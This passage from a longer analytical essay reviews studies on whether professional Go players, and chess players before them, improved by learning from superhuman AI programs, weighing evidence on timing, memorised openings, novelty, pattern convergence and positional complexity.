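| After Leela Zero | −0.28 points | −0.46 to −0.09 |

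The second row is good evidence that players with access improved more than conscripts. The first row is much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught players nothing, because its interval includes a fall of 0.28 points, as large as the one after Leela Zero.

Shin and colleagues note that besides losing access to AI, conscripts lacked time to study and couldn't keep up with recent trends in the game. To check whether service alone made players worse, they looked in the 2020 version at men who served in 2015, before any strong program existed. The difference was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.09, but the paper doesn't make clear which group did better. If the conscripts did worse, service alone could have worsened their play by up to 0.26 points per move, which is nearly as much as the benefit attributed to AI. If they did better, it could still have worsened their play by up to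 0.10, given the standard error.

### Was it the reasoning?

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI only once they could see its reasoning, not just its actions. The timing is consistent with this, but Leela Zero differed from AlphaGo in several other ways that could also have helped them learn.

One difference is that players could see far fewer moves from AlphaGo than from Leela Zero. AlphaGo played five games against Lee. According to the 2020 version, it then won 64 games online, and in May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games it had played against itself. That makes about 120 games, many of them released late in the period. Anyone with Leela Zero could generate as many superhuman moves as they liked.

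Players could also choose which positions to study. AlphaGo's games rarely contained the exact problem a professional had faced in last week's match, but she could enter that position into Leela Zero and find her mistake. She could also play against the program every day. Any of these advantages might have helped even if Leela Zero had shown only its best move.

The military comparison can't separate these explanations, because conscripts lacked not only winning probabilities and expected lines to study, but also an opponent who was always available and a way to check their own games. A proper test would give one group unlimited access to a program that shows only its best move, and another group the same program with probabilities and lines. Das and Chernova compared roughly similar groups of beginners, but no one has run such an experiment with professional Go players.

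*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) quotes interviews with Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020. He had used a program since 2017, partly to predict what opponents would do early in a game. Players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves had been mistakes. He said the programs had made this "almost meaningless", because they show the winning probability after every move. Professionals had been giving each other reasons for moves for centuries, so the new and valuable part for him seems to have been an accurate evaluation of each move.

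### A second study with an earlier starting date

Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from several countries, taking the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update made the Go program Leela the first publicly available program to surpass the best human players. Before the update, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap was smaller by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

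They describe what such programs offer very differently from Shin and colleagues, saying that AI "does not yet explain why" one choice is better and only gives feedback on whether a choice was good or poor. Both descriptions are fair, because an expected line of moves shows what a move leads to, which is part of the reason for playing it, but the player still has to work out why the final position is good.

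The earlier date is a problem for the comparison between actions and reasoning. If Choi and colleagues are right about Leela, players could already consult a superhuman program during the last eight months of the period in which they supposedly saw only AlphaGo's moves.

The improvement was also gradual. Choi and colleagues fitted one straight line to the quarters before the release and another to the quarters after it. Their coefficients imply the following gains over the earlier trend:

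| Quarter | Gain per move |
|---|---|
| April to June 2017 | 0.15 points |
| October to December 2017 | 0.39 points |
| October to December 2018 | 0.85 points |
| October to December 2019 | 1.31 points |

A straight line is only an approximation, but professionals plausibly needed years to absorb so much new material. If so, the dates are weak evidence about the cause. A slow improvement that began in early 2017 would look small when averaged over the months before October 2017 and much larger afterwards, whether players were learning from lines of play, probabilities or practice.

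### Who improved

Players under 27 improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move. Choi and colleagues think younger players were more willing and better able to use the programs, but they had no data on how much anyone used them. Older players probably used them too, so the difference between the age groups is a poor measure of the total effect. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest.

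Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than stronger ones, but even the top players improved. The gap shrank by up to 49% for players in the bottom fifth of the rankings and by up to 45% for those in the top tenth.

The improvement affected game results as well as engine scores. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Part of that rise could have happened without AI, since young players tend to get stronger and old ones weaker. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points.

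To test whether practice alone could explain the gains, they looked at Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015, and found no improvement after its release. They conclude that players needed a superior program, not just more practice. But Crazy Stone's Elo rating was just under 2,000, while the best humans were rated about 3,800. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 30,000 games against them. Practising against such a weak program is unlikely to help a professional, so the result doesn't show whether unlimited practice against a very strong one would help.

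### Memorised openings or better judgement

Most of the gains came early in the game, when a player can use moves she prepared at home. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Since each player makes half of the moves, she gained about 3.0 extra points in her first 15 moves, which is two thirds of the roughly 4.5 she gained in her first 90.

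Professionals also began to choose the program's top-ranked moves more often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a steep rise in this agreement since 2017 and suggests that people may be copying AI's solutions and passing them on. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the extra rise in agreement among younger players was largest for the program's top move (3.1 percentage points) and smaller when any of its top five moves counted (1.8 points). One would expect this if younger players had studied the very best moves.

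Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether memorisation could explain everything. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. They then examined moves that a player was unlikely to have learned by heart:

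- About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- By the 21st move, 99% of games had followed a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. Quality still rose between moves 21 and 50.
- When an opponent first departed from KataGo's choice, the player's reply was better than it would have been before AI.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings, but they could still have memorised smaller parts. Go openings develop corner by corner, so a board that nobody has seen before can contain a corner that both players know well. A player might also have memorised a move that Leela Zero preferred and KataGo ranked second, and this would count under the first test as a move she had found herself.

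A memorised corner sequence can come up in many games, unlike the highlighted square in the king-and-pawn endgame, and the player has to recognise when it fits the rest of the board. But memorising sequences is a narrower kind of learning than improving one's judgement in every type of position.

### New moves that used to be mistakes

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more inventive. For each game, they found the novel move, meaning the first move that produced a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game in the database. After the arrival of superhuman AI, novel moves came earlier in the game. This was still true when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, so that repeating a sequence from those games would not count as novel.

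Novel moves also became much better. These figures, from their main regression, show average quality compared with a familiar move before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 points |
| Novel moves | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

Before AI, departing from known lines of play usually weakened a player's position, but afterwards it did almost no harm. Players may have tested new ideas on a program first, and so played fewer bad ones in matches.

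The paper's title suggests that AI improved decisions *by* increasing novelty, but the results provide little evidence for this. Each game has only one novel move, so among 60 moves that improve by the amounts in the table, it contributes about 3% of the total improvement. Early novelty could be a sign of wider experimentation that also improved other moves, but the paper leaves cause and effect to future research.

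### Fewer patterns in the corners

Players can be more inventive than their predecessors and still play alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied joseki, the standard patterns with which professionals begin play in a corner. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and tracked how often professionals used each one from 2003 to 2021.

For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns together made up 8% to 13% of those played. After Leela was released, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. The new most popular pattern had almost never been played before, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The older favourites quickly disappeared.

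The researchers also calculated a concentration index, in which *s* is the share of each pattern:

$$\text{concentration} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The chance that two randomly chosen corners follow the same pattern rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Professionals also spent less time than before on these opening patterns and more on the later, less predictable part of the game. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had already worked out the patterns at home with a program. This shift in time is some of the best evidence that part of the improvement came from preparation.

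The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because AI doesn't explain its choices, only very good players can understand a new pattern and handle the moves that follow. This is plausible and fits the theorem by Chen and colleagues that people need some knowledge of their own to use a machine's output. But top players may also have converged more because they spend more time preparing, or because their better-prepared opponents leave them fewer good alternatives.

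Other measures show no such loss of variety. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) classified 118,348 games played since 1600 by their first two moves. By this measure, variety had been falling since the 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It rose moderately after AI arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level.

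The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The first two stones mostly settle which points near the corners the players occupy, and AI had little effect on these choices. The sequences that follow in each corner are longer, so AI's preferences can eliminate many more options there. Beheim also found that one of the main families of openings branched out widely in the internet era, then narrowed again after 2016.

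### More complicated positions

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle of the game, where Shin, Kim and Kim had found no improvement. It measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other.

To do this, they treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. They added a stone at random and recorded how this changed KataGo's forecast of who would own each part of the board. Two parts are strongly linked if their forecasts shift together and they are close to each other. The number of open points around a group also affects its links. "Strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If two parts have a link of strength *w*, the tension is *w*, and if three parts all have links of strength *w* to one another, it is 2*w*. Tension is therefore high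 when a single move can affect many unsettled parts of the board.

Go professionals have played with higher tension since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, and their tension is now close to Leela Zero's. Cerioli and colleagues think professionals learned from AI to leave more fights unresolved, where earlier players would have simplified the position.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI was the only cause. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early versions of Crazy Stone appeared around then, but programs were still far weaker than professionals. Choi and colleagues saw no improvement in play even after the 2015 version. Cerioli and colleagues also had no comparison group of players without AI, and they used about 150 games for each four-year period.

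Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Complete beginners produce the most tension, because they start fights everywhere and leave their stones in danger. Professionals now take on more complicated positions than before, but they still make more errors as fights accumulate late in the middle game, while programs' error rates stay low.

This could also affect how to interpret the earlier result about the middle of the game. If positions there became harder after 2016 and the human-AI gap stayed the same, players may have improved without narrowing it. To check this, researchers would need to compare moves from equally difficult positions before and after AI.

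### Chess computers that explained nothing

Chess history is another reason to doubt that players need to see a program's reasoning. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which were weaker than the best human players. According to Choi and colleagues, these machines gave only a single move.

Western players could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had almost no access to them until the late 1980s. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* summarises the results for more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games. Players with access to the computers improved faster. Weaker players benefited more, because a computer had to be better than its user to be much use for training, and because it could replace human opponents who were hard to find.

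The two groups lived in very different chess cultures, so computer access may not fully explain the difference. But if the finding is right, practice against a stronger machine can improve unassisted performance without any explanation. Leela Zero offered the same kind of practice to professionals, who for the first time had an opponent stronger than any of them. Some of the gains in Go might have come from such practice alone.

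Training with chess computers also made players worse at noticing and exploiting human mistakes, because the computers didn't make the same ones. A grandmaster in the study by Schut and colleagues had a similar complaint about one of AlphaZero's moves.

Chess programs later became much stronger than any human and could show evaluations and lines of play, as Leela Zero did for Go. If seeing these were enough to improve play, chess should have had a similar jump. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) looked for one in 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. It compared each move with the choice of a modern version of Stockfish.

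Play mostly improved steadily, except that young players made a large jump in the late 1990s. Personal computers, strong engines and the internet all spread around then, so it is hard to attribute the jump to any one of them. Engines based on neural networks, which arrived in the late 2010s, had no marked effect on the best players. The best players' accuracy and the strength of the best available engine rose together over the whole period (a correlation of 0.75), but any two things that increase over the same decades will be correlated.

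Some top players thought the new engines had changed how they played. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made his style very different. He may have learned a good deal from moves alone, because DeepMind had at first published only the program's games, ten in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. By 2019, however, players could also analyse positions with an open-source engine built on the same ideas.

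The difference between the two games may come mainly from where players started. Chess professionals had studied with superhuman engines for more than ten years before neural networks arrived, so the new engines could only refine what they knew. Within about a year, Go professionals went from having programs that played like amateurs to having programs that none of them could beat. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them too well. This may have hidden some progress, since Go professionals improved most in the opening.
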